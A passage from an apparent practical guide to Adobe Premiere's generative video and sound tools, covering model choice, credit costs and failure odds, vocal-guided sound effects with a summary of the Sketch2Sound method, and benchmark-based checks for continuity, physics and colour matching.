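Kling 3.0 and Gen-4.5 support the right aspect ratio, but they are ruled out because Adobe documents only a first-frame input for them. That leaves Firefly Video, Veo 3.1 and Luma's models.

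Length matters more than usual here because trimming either end of the clip would remove a frame that the editor chose. Ray3.14 generates five seconds, so the editor would have to play the clip at 125 per cent speed to fit it into four, which would make the hand move faster, or the director would have to accept a longer shot. Veo 3.1 has a four-second setting, so it is the one to try first. Adobe's guide applies the eight-second rule to general references, not to first and last frames, but the editor should still check that the four-second setting remains available after adding both stills.

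The frame rate also needs different treatment here. A four-second clip at 24 frames per second has 96 frames. If the editor reinterprets the file at 25, it lasts only 3.84 seconds and leaves a four-frame hole before the next shot. The clip fills the gap if it plays at its original speed, though the hand may hitch slightly as it reaches for the receiver.

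## Working out what a clip will cost

A five-second clip of the ringing telephone at 1080p costs 500 credits with Firefly and 75 with Kling 2.5 Turbo. Some attempts will be unusable, so the finished shot usually costs more than a single clip.

### Allowances and plans

Unused credits don't carry over. According to Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, updated on 27 November 2026, the balance resets each month on the plan's billing date. Knowing that date helps on a busy project, because an editor with 4,000 credits a month can spend one allowance the day before the reset and the next one the day after.

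Adobe divides its generative features into standard and premium. Most standard features, such as filling part of a photograph with a Firefly model in Photoshop, cost one credit, and some plans allow unlimited use of them. Premium features need more computing power and cost more. Video generation and anything made with a partner model are premium, so the telephone clip costs credits even on a plan with unlimited standard generations.

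| Plan | Credits a month | Premium features | 5-second Firefly clips at 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiere only, individual, since 17 June 2025 | 25 | Yes | 0 |
| Premiere only, individual, before that date | 500 | Yes | 1 |
| Creative Cloud Standard | 25 | Yes | 0 |
| Creative Cloud Pro, individual or Teams | 4,000 | Yes | 8 |
| Premiere only, Teams | 25 or 500 | No | Trial only |
| Firefly Standard | 2,000 | Yes | 4 |
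| Firefly Pro | 4,000 | Yes | 8 |

The first row has changed since spring. In April, Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* listed no premium access for individual Premiere-only subscribers beyond two trial videos. They now have access, but their 25 credits are only enough for two sound effects, and even the Kling clip takes 75. Adobe describes the trial videos as an offer for plans without premium access, so these subscribers may have lost their two free clips when they gained access.

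Credits from several plans add up, so an editor can combine a Premiere subscription with a Firefly plan. But colleagues can't share credits. If three editors on a Teams plan have 4,000 credits each, the one making all the inserts has only 4,000. Some large enterprise customers can buy a shared pool, which employees draw on after using up their own allowances.

### Prices by model

The table gives the credits per second that Adobe listed on 4 December for models available in Premiere, plus the Firefly rates from the credits FAQ. The last column gives the cost of filling the four-second gap in the kitchen scene, using the clip lengths on the Firefly website. An asterisk marks a price that Adobe offers "for a limited time".

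| Model | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | Filling four seconds at 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly Video | 50 | 100 | 500 (5 s) |
| Veo 3.1* | 50 | 50 | 200 (4 s) |
| Veo 3.1 Fast* | 20 | 20 | 80 (4 s) |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | – | 15 | 75 (5 s) |
| Kling 3.0, silent | 20 | 25 | 100 (4 s) |
| Kling 3.0, with sound | 25 | 35 | 140 (4 s) |
| Luma Ray2 | 50 | 100 | 400 or more |
| Luma Ray3 | 100 | 125 | 625 (5 s) |
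| Luma Ray3.14* | 40 | 80 | 400 (5 s) |
| Luma Ray3.14 HDR* | 120 | 240 | 1,200 (5 s) |
| Seedance 2.0 | 90 | 180 | 720 or more |

Firefly also has a 540p setting at 20 credits a second. Its rates haven't changed since April, but Adobe publishes them for video generation in general. For Premiere, Adobe says in the FAQ only that the cost varies and refers readers to the partner models. The Ray3.14 prices are also uncertain, because Adobe lists them without the words "per second". The task bar shows the actual charge for both models.

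Two models are missing from the table. Adobe gives a price only for version 1.2 of Gemini Omni Flash, and it doesn't list that version for Premiere. Kling 3.0 Omni has two sets of prices for different Firefly features, and neither mentions Premiere. Silent 1080p video costs 25 credits a second in one set and 40 in the other.

The limited-time prices may not last. In August, laughlin_6765 (2026) reported in *Veo 3.1 Fail* that two Veo generations had cost 600 credits each. Veo's longest clip is eight seconds and costs 400 credits at the December rate, so the price was probably higher in the summer. Adobe also warns that its listed rates apply only to the latest version of each app.

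A sound effect costs 10 credits per generation, whatever its length. Oh.N8 (2026) asked about the price on the Firefly website in *Not showing credits to be used in Generate sound effects*, and an Adobe community manager replied that each generation produces four variations of up to 30 seconds. One Firefly clip at 1080p costs as much as 50 sound effect generations. Generative Extend is closer to video in price, at 100 credits for each second it adds to 1080p footage at 24 frames per second.

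### The cost of a usable clip

If one attempt in four is good enough, an editor needs four attempts on average to get one usable clip. The average cost is therefore

credits per second × seconds generated ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

For a five-second Firefly clip at 1080p, that is 100 × 5 ÷ 0.25 = 2,000 credits. The one-in-four rate is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement. The next table applies it to three versions of the telephone shot, each with a monthly allowance of 4,000 credits.

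| | Firefly, 1080p, 5 s | Firefly, 720p, 5 s | Veo 3.1, 1080p, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 500 credits | 250 credits | 200 credits |
| Attempts in the allowance | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Average for a usable clip | 2,000 credits | 1,000 credits | 800 credits |
| Chance that every attempt fails | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |

The last row comes from multiplying together the chances that each attempt fails. For eight attempts, that is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. So about one editor in ten could spend a whole month's credits on the Firefly shot without getting a usable clip.

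This calculation treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. That is reasonable when the editor repeats the same prompt with new seeds. If the prompt describes something the model can't generate, all eight attempts may fail for the same reason. An editor who learns from each failure should do better than the figures in the table.

The reference frames can also change the price. If Veo's eight-second rule for general references also applies in Premiere, guiding the close-up with two frames of the kitchen doubles the price of each attempt to 400 credits and the average to 1,600. That is still less than Firefly at 1080p, but most of the saving is gone.

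Real success rates can be much lower than one in four. Gauher_Jaan3978 (2025), in *Idea*, often needed 18 to 22 retries to get one satisfactory Firefly clip, at 500 credits per attempt. Veo 3.1 often produced a usable eight-second clip in one to three attempts, at 400 credits per attempt. The Firefly clip therefore took roughly 10,000 credits and the Veo clip at most 1,200. This is one person's experience from a year ago, on unspecified subjects, so it isn't enough to determine which model is better, but it does show how much the success rate matters. At one success in 20, an editor with eight attempts a month would get no usable clip in about two months out of three.

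A more expensive model is worth its price if the ratio of its success rate to the cheaper model's is greater than the ratio of their prices. Veo 3.1 costs two and a half times as much as Veo 3.1 Fast. If Veo 3.1 Fast succeeds once in ten attempts, Veo 3.1 has to succeed more than once in four to be cheaper overall.

The editor can estimate these rates by keeping a tally for each model, but small samples are unreliable. If three of 12 attempts produce usable clips, the estimated rate is 25 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. ProVideo Coalition noted that what counts as usable also depends on the project and the editor's tolerance. A placeholder that only has to show the director that a telephone appears in the shot will succeed far more often than a clip for the finished film, so the two need separate tallies.

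### From credits to money

The price of a credit depends on how the editor gets it. Adobe's *Credit add-on plans* lists 2,000 credits for US$9.99 a month, or about half a cent each. The 7,000-credit plan costs US$29.99, or about 0.43 cents a credit. The 10,000-credit plan costs US$49.99, which is more per credit than the 7,000-credit plan.

Creative Cloud Pro costs US$69.99 a month on an annual contract, according to Adobe's February 2026 *Changes to Creative Cloud for individuals plans including students and teachers plans*. Dividing that price by 4,000 credits gives 1.75 cents a credit, but this assigns the whole subscription price to generation, even though the plan also includes more than 20 applications.

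| Average cost of a usable clip | At the 2,000-credit add-on price | As a share of the Pro subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly, 1080p, 5 s | $10 | $35 |
| Firefly, 720p, 5 s | $5 | $17.50 |
| Veo 3.1, 1080p, 4 s | $4 | $14 |

The add-on column is the useful one for an editor who already has Premiere and has run out of credits. A US$9.99 add-on buys exactly four Firefly attempts at 1080p. If one attempt in four succeeds, that averages one success per add-on, but there is a 32 per cent chance that all four attempts fail.

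The cheapest plan depends on which other programs the editor needs. In July, Adobe offered single applications from US$22.99 a month. At that price, Premiere with the 7,000-credit add-on comes to US$52.98, which is less than Creative Cloud Pro and includes 3,025 more credits. But an editor who already pays US$54.99 for Creative Cloud Standard can move to Pro for another US$15 and gain 3,975 credits, at less than 0.4 cents each. These US prices exclude tax, and other countries have their own prices.

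Adobe's advertised clip counts are a poor basis for a budget. Its add-on page advertises "up to 20 five-second videos" for 2,000 credits, or 100 credits a video, which is Firefly's price at 540p. At 1080p, 2,000 credits cover only four. The buyer in *Firefly PRO charging me 500 credits to create image to video* (2025) expected 70 videos from a 7,000-credit plan, but each one cost 500 credits, so the plan covered only 14.

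### Spending less

If Premiere offers 540p, drafting a five-second Firefly clip at that resolution costs 100 credits, a fifth of the 1080p price. Four drafts cost 400 credits and may show that the prompt produces the wrong kind of phone or unwanted camera movement.

A low-resolution draft tests the prompt, but the editor still has to pay for a new clip at full size. That clip will normally differ from the draft, even with the same seed, because a larger picture needs a larger block of starting noise.

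Drafts save credits only if they improve the prompt enough. Suppose four drafts raise the success rate at 1080p from one in four to one in two. The average cost falls from 2,000 credits to 1,400, made up of 400 for the drafts and 1,000 for the 1080p clips. If the drafts don't raise the success rate, the average cost rises to 2,400. The break-even point is a success rate of about 31 per cent, a modest improvement on one in four.

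Another option is to keep the good draft and enlarge it. Adobe lists Topaz Astra, a video upscaler on the Firefly website, at 5 or 10 credits a second for 1080p. Enlarging a five-second draft therefore costs at most 50 credits, or 150 including the draft. But the upscaler has to invent the missing detail, and the editor again has to move files between a website and the timeline.

Low-resolution drafts save little or nothing on some partner models. Veo costs the same at 720p and 1080p, and Kling 3.0 without sound is only 5 credits a second cheaper at 720p. Drafting with Veo 3.1 Fast and finishing with Veo 3.1 saves more, but a prompt that works on one may need changes for the other.

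Stills are a cheaper way to test composition. Premiere 27.0 can generate an image with GPT Image 2 for 5, 20 or 80 credits, depending on the resolution. A still won't show whether the receiver trembles convincingly, but the editor can use stills to settle the phone, table and camera angle, then use the chosen one as the video's first frame.

Sound is worth turning off when the scene doesn't need it. With Kling 3.0 at 1080p, this cuts the price from 35 credits a second to 25, though it saves nothing with Veo.

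### Charges for failed generations

Adobe takes the credits when the editor clicks Generate. If the generation doesn't finish, Adobe typically returns them within minutes, though in rare cases this can take up to 24 hours, particularly for video. If the credits still haven't been returned by then, Adobe advises contacting support. This policy covers only technical failures, so the editor doesn't get credits back for a finished clip with visual mistakes, such as a telephone with two receivers.

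The refund delay matters when the balance is low. An editor with 600 credits who loses 500 to a failed clip has only 100 until the refund arrives, too few to try again at 1080p.

A year ago, by contrast, users were told that Adobe was not offering refunds at the time. The replies, dated 26 December and 2 January, are in *Credits Are Being Deducted Even When Video Generation Fails* (2025), a long thread on Adobe's user forum. One person there reported losing 625 credits on a failed Ray3 clip, the current price of five seconds at 1080p, and another reported losing 1,500 in a crash.

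The answer to whether failed generations use up credits changed within two weeks. On 15 January, a community manager wrote in *Credits Are Being Deducted Even When Video Generation Fails* that credits should return after an error, and that in tests they had returned within about a minute. The same day, a user complained that none had come back after several days. A reply in *credits deplete* that month added that, on the website, credits return only if the user doesn't reload the page before the error appears.

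Complaints continued after that. The replies to laughlin_6765 said that refunds were automatic, and that missing credits usually meant the clip had been completed and was in the generation history. DALEFFE (2026), in *deducted my credits*, had already checked the history. A failed dubbing job had taken 2,048 of 4,000 credits, and when support asked DALEFFE to reproduce the failure, too few credits were left to run the job again.

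These cases come from Firefly's features rather than Premiere's timeline. They can't show how often refunds go wrong, because people rarely post on a forum about refunds that arrive on time, but they are a good reason to keep a record. Before an expensive generation, the editor can take a screenshot of the balance and the price in the task bar. If the clip doesn't appear, it makes sense to check the Generation history bin before clicking Generate again.

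### Credit information in Premiere

The task bar shows the price of a generation, but Adobe puts the remaining balance in a different place, under the profile icon.

Versions 26.5.1 and 26.5.2 clarified the information about credit use and premium features, but Adobe doesn't describe what changed on screen. Version 27.0 improved the tool's warnings and fixed a fault on some Macs that could hide the profile icon, and with it the balance, after the user left full-screen mode.

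When an editor runs out of credits, Adobe charges for more only if the editor chooses to buy them, according to its *Generative credits access and use*. Otherwise the editor waits for the monthly reset. After using their 50,000 monthly credits, Firefly Premium subscribers can still queue up to 20 videos at a time on Firefly, with no promised finishing time, but Adobe doesn't mention this option for Premiere.

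Before version 27.0, Premiere could leave a placeholder in the sequence when it cancelled a generation for lack of credits. Editors still using 26.5 should check for these placeholders before they export.

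## Generating sound effects

Generating a sound effect uses only 10 credits, and ProVideo Coalition's reviewer expected sound effects to be much more useful than generated video for many editors. They are also easier to make convincing, because few viewers know what a particular light switch sounds like and a generated click only has to be plausible. A telephone in generated video has to match the one viewers saw a moment ago.

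### From an audio range to a finished effect

1. Find or add an audio track with empty space below the shot. The tool doesn't support 5.1 tracks (six-channel surround), so use a stereo track.
2. Select the Generative Media Tool and drag across the stretch where the sound belongs.
3. Choose Generate Sound Effects in the task bar and describe the sound.
4. Record a vocal guide if the timing matters.
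5. Check the price and generate.
6. Play the four variations with the picture and choose one.
7. Move and trim the clip, then set its volume against the other tracks.

Before version 27.0, Premiere could let an editor draw a range on a 5.1 track anyway, according to Adobe's release notes. ProVideo Coalition noted in September that Premiere saves all four variations with the project, so the editor can return to the other three if the first choice sounds wrong in the mix.

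The Firefly website limits generated sound effects to 30 seconds. If the same limit applies in Premiere, a longer background sound requires generating a second clip or using Generative Extend. Adobe Research's *When audio runs short, Premiere Pro extends ambience and room tone* (2025) states that Generative Extend and the sound-effects model share a foundation.

The website has the clearest instructions for recording a guide. According to Adobe's *Generate Sound effects*, the user places the playhead on the frame where the sound should start and presses Record. After a three-second countdown, the video plays silently while the user performs the sound. Adobe's *Generate sound effects using your voice as a guide* gives a limit of 30 seconds or the length of the video, whichever is shorter, and adds that the user can upload an audio file instead of recording.

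The text prompt sets the kind of sound, and Adobe says a voice recording can guide its rhythm, timing and intensity. For example, if the prompt is "a heavy wooden door slams" and the editor shouts "bah" one second into the recording, the result should be a slam at one second, without the shout.

### How a model can follow a voice

*Sketch2Sound* (Flores García, Nieto and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Adobe and Northwestern University, describes a method for this kind of control. The method starts from an existing diffusion model that generates sounds from text. The model works on compressed audio, in which a list of 64 numbers represents each 25 milliseconds of sound.

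From the voice recording, their software measures three curves at the same 25-millisecond steps: loudness, pitch and brightness. Brightness is the average position of the sound's energy between low and high frequencies, so a hiss is brighter than a rumble. A small trained layer, *p*, converts the curves, *c*, into numbers of the same shape as the noisy audio, *z*. The model then receives their sum:

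*z* + *p*(*c*)

As the model removes the noise, the curves guide the sound at each moment, and the text determines what kind of sound it is. The model receives only the curves from the voice, so the words and most of the voice's character are lost.

The researchers trained the model on ordinary sound effects, so they didn't need recordings of people imitating sounds. They measured the curves of each effect, and the model learned to rebuild the effect from noise using its curves and description. They also hid each curve at random 20 per cent of the time so that the model can work with only some of them.

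A voice can't imitate every detail of a door or an engine, and a model that follows the voice too closely produces something "speechlike". The researchers therefore smoothed the curves with a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbours. They tested the method by generating 10,000 sounds of up to five seconds from a public collection of vocal imitations.

| Version | Loudness error | Pitch error | Match to the text (higher is better) | Distance from professional effects (lower is better) |
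|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13.41 dB | 13.91 semitones | 0.273 | 2.57 |
| Text and loudness | 3.88 dB | 12.45 semitones | 0.230 | 2.69 |
| All three curves, smoothed | 3.60 dB | 1.49 semitones | 0.211 | 2.51 |
| All three curves, unsmoothed | 1.87 dB | 0.45 semitones | 0.152 | 3.53 |

The voice clearly controls loudness and pitch, but the sound matches the text less closely, with the match score falling by almost a quarter between the first row and the third. The distance score got slightly better on the measure used here but slightly worse on a second version of it. Flores García and colleagues considered the loss of quality nearly negligible in most cases. However, all these scores come from software, and the paper reports no listening test, so whether an editor would hear the difference remains open.

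Other findings were that better imitations gave better effects and that the room tone of the recording tended to leak into the result. It therefore helps to switch off a noisy fan before recording. Stray bursts of loudness can also produce unwanted sounds. With the prompt "forest ambience", the model added birdsong wherever the guide got louder, although the prompt didn't mention birds.

The link to Adobe's product is fairly well documented, at least for the website. Flores Garcia, Nieto and colleagues announced on the *Sketch2Sound* project page in September 2025 that Firefly's Generate Sound Effects beta incorporated their model. Adobe Research (2025) doesn't name the paper, but it traces the feature to Project Super Sonic, demonstrated in October 2024, and presents two of the paper's co-authors as researchers behind it. Premiere's voice control works much the same way for the user, so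 it probably uses a related model, but Adobe hasn't published its settings or promised that Premiere follows pitch or brightness.

### A switch click and a hum

Later in the kitchen drama it gets dark, and the woman turns on an old fluorescent light. The shot lasts four seconds, or 100 frames at 25 frames per second. With frames numbered from 0, she presses the switch at frame 30 and the tube lights up at frame 36.

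| Event | Frame | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 30 | 1.20 s |
| Hum begins | 36 | 1.44 s |
| Cut to the next shot | 100 | 4.00 s |

To make both sounds at once, the editor marks the whole shot and writes, "An old plastic light switch clicks once, then a fluorescent tube hums steadily in a small kitchen." For the vocal guide, the editor stays silent for 1.2 seconds, clicks their tongue, and hums from when the light comes on until the shot ends. Rehearsing helps, because someone who waits to see the finger move will typically react about a fifth of a second late, which is five frames.

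The click may be too short for the guide to control. In the *Sketch2Sound* tests, the median filter used for smoothing covered ten steps, or 250 milliseconds. A 50-millisecond tongue click fills only two of those steps, so the filter would erase it from the curves. The start of the hum would remain, because a median filter removes brief peaks but keeps lasting changes. If Premiere smooths the voice in a similar way, the hum will follow the guide better than the click.

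Suppose the best variation has its click at frame 33 and its hum at frame 37. Moving the clip three frames earlier fixes the click, but the hum then starts at frame 34, before the light comes on. It also leaves the last three frames of the shot silent. If the click has died away before the hum begins, the editor can cut the clip between the two sounds and move each part separately.

Generating the two sounds separately avoids the problem but uses another 10 credits. The first prompt is "single click of an old plastic light switch, close, no echo", and the second is "steady low hum of a fluorescent tube in a small kitchen". Neither needs a vocal guide. If the click peaks 0.4 seconds (ten frames) into its clip, the clip should start at frame 20 so that the click lands on frame 30. If the timing can't be exact, slightly late is better than early, because people are used to seeing an event before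 they hear it.

The separate hum starts at frame 36 and can continue past the end of the shot. The light is still on after the cut, so a hum that stopped with the picture would draw attention to the edit. The editor can also lower the hum under dialogue without weakening the click. Adobe's *Adding ambience, dialogue, and creating the final mix* builds a scene on the website the same way, with the ambience on its own track at a lower volume.

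A generated sound effect can differ from the location recording in a less obvious way. Fluorescent lights hum at about 100 hertz in Europe and 120 in North America, a difference of roughly three semitones. Nobody will mind the wrong hum by itself, but if the next shot includes the sound of the real light, the pitch may change at the cut.

A single generation works better when the sounds form one irregular sequence. If the tube buzzes twice, fails, and then lights, the editor can perform that rhythm while watching the flicker. Bursts of a third of a second are long enough that the filter won't remove them. Building the same sequence from separate clips would be fiddly.

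Either way, the effect has to sound as if it comes from the room. Digital Production notes that a final mix needs deliberate control of perspective and loudness. A switch across the kitchen should be quieter and have more echo than one beside the camera.

### One model for effects, and sound from video models

Adobe describes its sound-effects model as commercially safe, but doesn't explain why Premiere offers no alternative. On the Firefly website, Adobe (2026) does offer a partner model for speech, from the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. One likely reason Premiere has no partner model for sound effects is the vocal guide, since the Record button would be useless with a model that accepts only text.

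Partner models can still produce sound in Premiere when they generate it together with a video. For the telephone close-up, such a model could make the bell ring as the receiver trembles, with no separate step to align them. But the sound and picture come from one generation, so an editor who likes the picture but not the bell can't regenerate only the bell with the video model, and a new attempt may also change the telephone.

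The bell also has to ring before and after the close-up, in shots that the video model didn't make. A separate effect can run under all three shots, so the audience hears the same telephone throughout. The simplest solution is often to keep the generated picture, mute its sound and add a separate ring.

The editor can try to rescue a soundtrack that came with a video by using Premiere's Enhance Audio. No Film School's *Bad Interview Audio?* explains that the tool splits a mixed recording into speech, music, ambience, sound effects and reverb. But the bell and the rattle of the receiver are both sound effects, so the tool would probably leave them together.

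Turning sound on later requires regenerating the clip. Before version 27.0, this could cause faults if the original was silent.

### Sync to Video, music and soundscapes

Adobe doesn't explain how Sync to Video, the alignment button in version 27.0, finds the right moment for an effect. The kitchen switch would be a good test, because the finger presses it six frames before the light comes on. Software that matches sound to the biggest visible change could put the click at the moment the light comes on instead of at the press.

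Generate Music makes tracks from one second to five minutes long. Adobe instructs the editor to describe a mood, style or instruments, and the "Video to prompt" option can write the description from the video above the range. The editor can leave the tempo on automatic or set it in beats per minute (BPM), and can make the track loop.

Setting the tempo helps when cuts should fall on the beat. The number of frames per beat is 60 × the frame rate ÷ BPM. At 25 frames per second, 120 BPM gives 12.5 frames per beat, so every other beat falls between two frames. A beat lasts exactly 12 frames at 125 BPM and 15 at 100 BPM.

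Editing the automatic description can improve the results. In TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly just added three new AI audio tools*, a reviewer uploaded a 27-second clip to the website and got four usable but rather generic tracks from the suggested prompt. The tracks improved considerably when the reviewer added words such as "jazz" and "cinematic" and raised the energy setting.

Generate Soundscape needs no prompt. It analyses up to 15 seconds of video and makes two tracks of ambience and two of sound effects, with four variations of each track. That gives the editor 16 clips to hear and 256 combinations, so it is quicker to choose the ambience first and then try the effects over it. A two-minute scene would need eight analyses, and the background could change at every join, so it would be safer to extend one good ambience track under the whole scene.

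ProVideo Coalition's reviewer had mixed results with the September beta. Some tracks were "nice and usable", while others were out of sync and inaccurate. Because the layers are on separate tracks, an editor can keep good ambience and delete a badly timed effect. Adobe calls the result a starting point.

### Recorded effects placed by software

Krotos, a sound-design software company, makes a Premiere plugin that matches sound to picture without generating any audio. The editor marks a region with in and out points, selects the elements to add, such as ambience, and clicks Analyse and Render. The plugin then places effects on the timeline. The plugin uses machine learning for the analysis, but the sounds come from a library of more than 100,000 recordings, according to Krotos.

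In one test on the company's site, the plugin identified fire and strong wind in a clip and placed four audio files, which the editor found well balanced straight away. Companies tend to publish tests that went well, so this doesn't prove that the plugin is better than Generate Soundscape. Both tools can get the timing wrong because they have to interpret the picture.

The recordings have a more dependable advantage when an object returns. If the woman turns the light off in a later scene, the audience should hear the same switch. A sound library may well have the "on" and "off" clicks from one recording session, but a newly generated click will probably sound like a different switch. For an ordinary click, it makes sense to search a library first. The generator is better suited to the tube that buzzes twice before it catches, because a recording is unlikely to match the rhythm of the flicker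 on screen.

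## Checking the result and dealing with failures

The telephone close-up is now in the gap between the shot of the woman looking up and the shot of her lifting the receiver. The checks below start with faults that rule a clip out, then move on to those Premiere can repair, so that you don't spend time matching the colour of a clip you can't use.

| Check | Signs of failure | Try first |
|---|---|---|
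| 1. The shot does its job in the scene | The phone is too small, or nobody can tell that it is ringing | A narrower prompt |
| 2. Objects and people match the shots around it | A different handset, a missing letter, a changed face | A new reference frame |
| 3. The movement is plausible | Things bend, merge, vanish or move without a cause | A shorter trim |
| 4. Colour, grain and sharpness match | The clip looks warmer, cleaner or softer than its neighbours | Correction in Premiere |
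| 5. The cuts at each end hold | A jump in position, or an unsteady first second | Moving the trim |

If the first remedy fails twice, another model is worth trying. After that, the editor should probably stop generating and repair the scene some other way.

### The shot in the scene

The editor can check the result by playing through the gap once, at normal speed and with sound, starting about ten seconds before it. Viewers should understand that the phone is ringing and nobody has answered. Someone who hasn't read the prompt is a better judge of this than the editor, who already knows what the clip should show.

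A request for a close-up often produces a shot framed too wide. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video systems on scripts that specified the camera work for every shot. The systems followed common requests far better than rare ones. An eye-level view scored 76 out of 100 and a static camera 74, but a tracking shot, in which the camera travels with the subject, scored 27 and a tilted angle 14. When a system missed the request, it most often produced a static camera, a wider framing or an eye-level view.

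"Static camera" is therefore a fairly safe phrase in the telephone prompt, but "seen from table height" is probably riskier. If the phone is too small, the editor can move the framing description to the start of the prompt and cut the least important details. Enlarging the clip by about 10 per cent may also be enough. If the framing is right but the ringing isn't obvious, adding a sound effect may solve the problem without a new picture.

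### Objects and people

The next step is to compare a frame of the clip with a frame of the wide shot. Premiere's Comparison View shows them side by side. For the telephone, the editor should check the shade of green, the shape of the handset, the side where the cord leaves the body and the phone's position on the table.

Lettering and small repeated details need a close look. Cheerful_beingd667 (2026) tried Firefly video for a book promotion in August and got the word "Preorder" without its second "r", an altered book cover, and nail polish that changed colour on a few fingers. An Adobe community manager replied that generative AI involves experimentation and errors occur. It is safer to ask for a blank surface and add the words or the real cover in Premiere.

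If the handset has the wrong shape, a reference frame that shows it clearly will usually help more than extra adjectives. Switching models may also help, especially with people. *MSBench* includes three models from Adobe's December list for Premiere, and its scores for consistency between shots are as follows.

| Model | Objects and clothing | Backgrounds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 57.9 |
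| Kling 3.0 | 92.0 | 85.8 | 58.6 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 94.1 | 86.1 | 78.3 |

These scores come from 250 scripts for videos of four or eight seconds. An AI model rated objects and backgrounds, and face-recognition software compared the faces, so the numbers in the last column aren't directly comparable with the others. Seedance is about 20 points ahead in that column. Huang and colleagues didn't count changes caused by a new viewpoint as errors. They also ignored lighting when they scored backgrounds, so a clip could do well on this test even if the daylight came from the wrong side.

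The test also differs from an editor's task because the models worked from text alone and made all the shots of a video themselves. An editor has reference frames to guide the model, but the new shot has to match a real kitchen. The automatic ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings of individual videos, with correlations of 0.46 for objects, 0.39 for backgrounds and 0.63 for faces. Even so, it makes sense to keep the woman's face out of a generated shot and show the telephone, or at most her hand, instead.

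### Why a reference frame can't guarantee continuity

A reference frame shows only one angle and one moment. If the close-up shows the back of the phone, the model still has to generate the cord and the wall without a reference. Even a first frame determines only how the clip opens.

*UnityShots* (2026), a paper on generating several connected shots, gives examples of this problem with people. Two open-source systems started from a reference portrait, but from the second shot onwards the hairline, clothing and skin tone no longer matched it, although the prompt hadn't changed. Kling made better-looking single shots but was less consistent when showing the same subject from different camera angles. The paper promotes a rival method, so its examples may not be typical, but they are relevant here because the kitchen scene also needs a new angle on a familiar subject.

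A starting image doesn't make the physics right either. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 600 scenes, once with text alone and once with a starting image. Seedance 2.5 did best overall, but Adobe's December list includes it for the Firefly website and not for Premiere.

| Seedance 2.5 | Text only | With a starting image |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instructions | 92.2 | 96.8 |
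| Geometry and space | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| Forces, momentum and energy | 30.0 | 29.0 |

The image helped the model follow the request but did not improve its handling of mechanics. A score of 30 doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the clips were correct, because Chen and colleagues converted physical measurements to points using thresholds they chose themselves. Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at the scores alone.

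How much this matters depends on the shot. Digital Production suggests that a brief insert behind a title may tolerate more error than a product shot of a jacket for a client who knows it in detail. The olive-green telephone falls between the two because viewers have seen it once, from across a room.

### Movement, frame by frame

It helps to play the clip at normal speed, then step through it one frame at a time. The best places to start are where objects touch: the receiver and its cradle, the phone and the table, and later the hand and the receiver. In a bad clip, the receiver may sink into the cradle, or the cord may merge with the table top. Following one object per pass is easier than watching the whole picture.

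*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such faults occur. Five models were each given the first frame and a caption for 2,486 real videos, which is similar to using a first frame in Premiere. Two trained annotators checked each of the 12,718 generated clips for physical faults, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Adobe offers two of the five models, or closely related ones, in Premiere.

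| | Kling 2.5 | Veo 3.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person clips tested | 1,738 | 1,696 |
| Share with at least one fault | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Average faults per clip | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| First-person clips tested | 416 | 402 |
| Share with at least one fault | 96.4% | 97.5% |

The researchers give the version only as Kling 2.5, while Adobe lists Kling 2.5 Turbo, so the two may not be identical. In third-person clips, the most common problems were objects that changed between frames for no reason and materials that behaved wrongly. In one clip, a piece of ice grew as it melted.

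These rates are probably too pessimistic for the telephone. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes with a clear physical process, such as melting or pouring, and a phone trembling on a table is much simpler. The first-person clips are closer to some shots in this scene, because they came from real kitchens and showed hands picking things up, cutting and pouring. If the director asks for the woman's own view of her hand reaching for the receiver, many attempts will probably fail.

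Not every fault matters to an audience. In a second test, 16 untrained viewers judged a mix of real and generated clips, and the researchers had made sure that every generated clip contained a clear fault. Viewers accepted real clips more often than generated ones by 25 to 37 percentage points in third-person clips, depending on the model, and by 48 to 62 points in first-person clips. Perfect judgment would have produced a gap of 100 points. A small error at the edge of a third-person shot may well go unnoticed, particularly if the shot lasts two seconds.

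Chatbots are unreliable at inspecting clips. In the same tests, Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74 per cent of the third-person clips with clearly visible faults. Newer models may do better, but an editor still needs to look at every frame.

Trimming is the first remedy because it is free. If the telephone receiver warps 4.3 seconds into a five-second clip, the first four seconds can fill the gap. If it warps at two seconds, the last three may be clean, and a three-second shot may be long enough. When the same fault returns in several attempts, the editor can simplify the action. For example, the telephone can sit still while the bell rings on the soundtrack, which leaves little for the model to get wrong. If that fails too, the next step is to change the model.

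### Colour, grain and sharpness

Playback resolution needs to be at Full for this check, since a lower setting hides differences in sharpness. The editor can then compare the shots on the Lumetri scopes, Premiere's graphs of brightness and colour, which show small shifts that the eye quickly adapts to.

Keuler (2025) used the scopes in this way to report a fault in Generative Extend. In version 25.2.1, brightness and colour changed at the first generated frame and stayed different for the whole extension. This is one person's report about the older tool, but such a jump would look the same on the scopes whichever tool produced it.

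Colour correction uses no credits, so it makes sense to try it before generating the clip again. The H.264 file limits how far the colours can be corrected, and correction can't move a shadow. If the light comes from the wrong side, the clip needs to be generated again with a better reference frame or a clearer description of the window in the prompt.

Filmed footage usually has fine noise that changes with every frame and is most visible in dark areas. A generated clip may look too clean beside it, but adding a little grain after colour correction can hide the difference. A slight blur helps if the clip is too sharp. Sharpening a soft clip strengthens its edges but doesn't restore missing detail, such as scratches on a table, so a higher-resolution model is a better remedy.

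### The cuts at each end

The last check is to loop a couple of seconds around each cut. At the first cut, the telephone should appear roughly where the woman is looking. At the second, the receiver must still be down, because she lifts it in the next shot.

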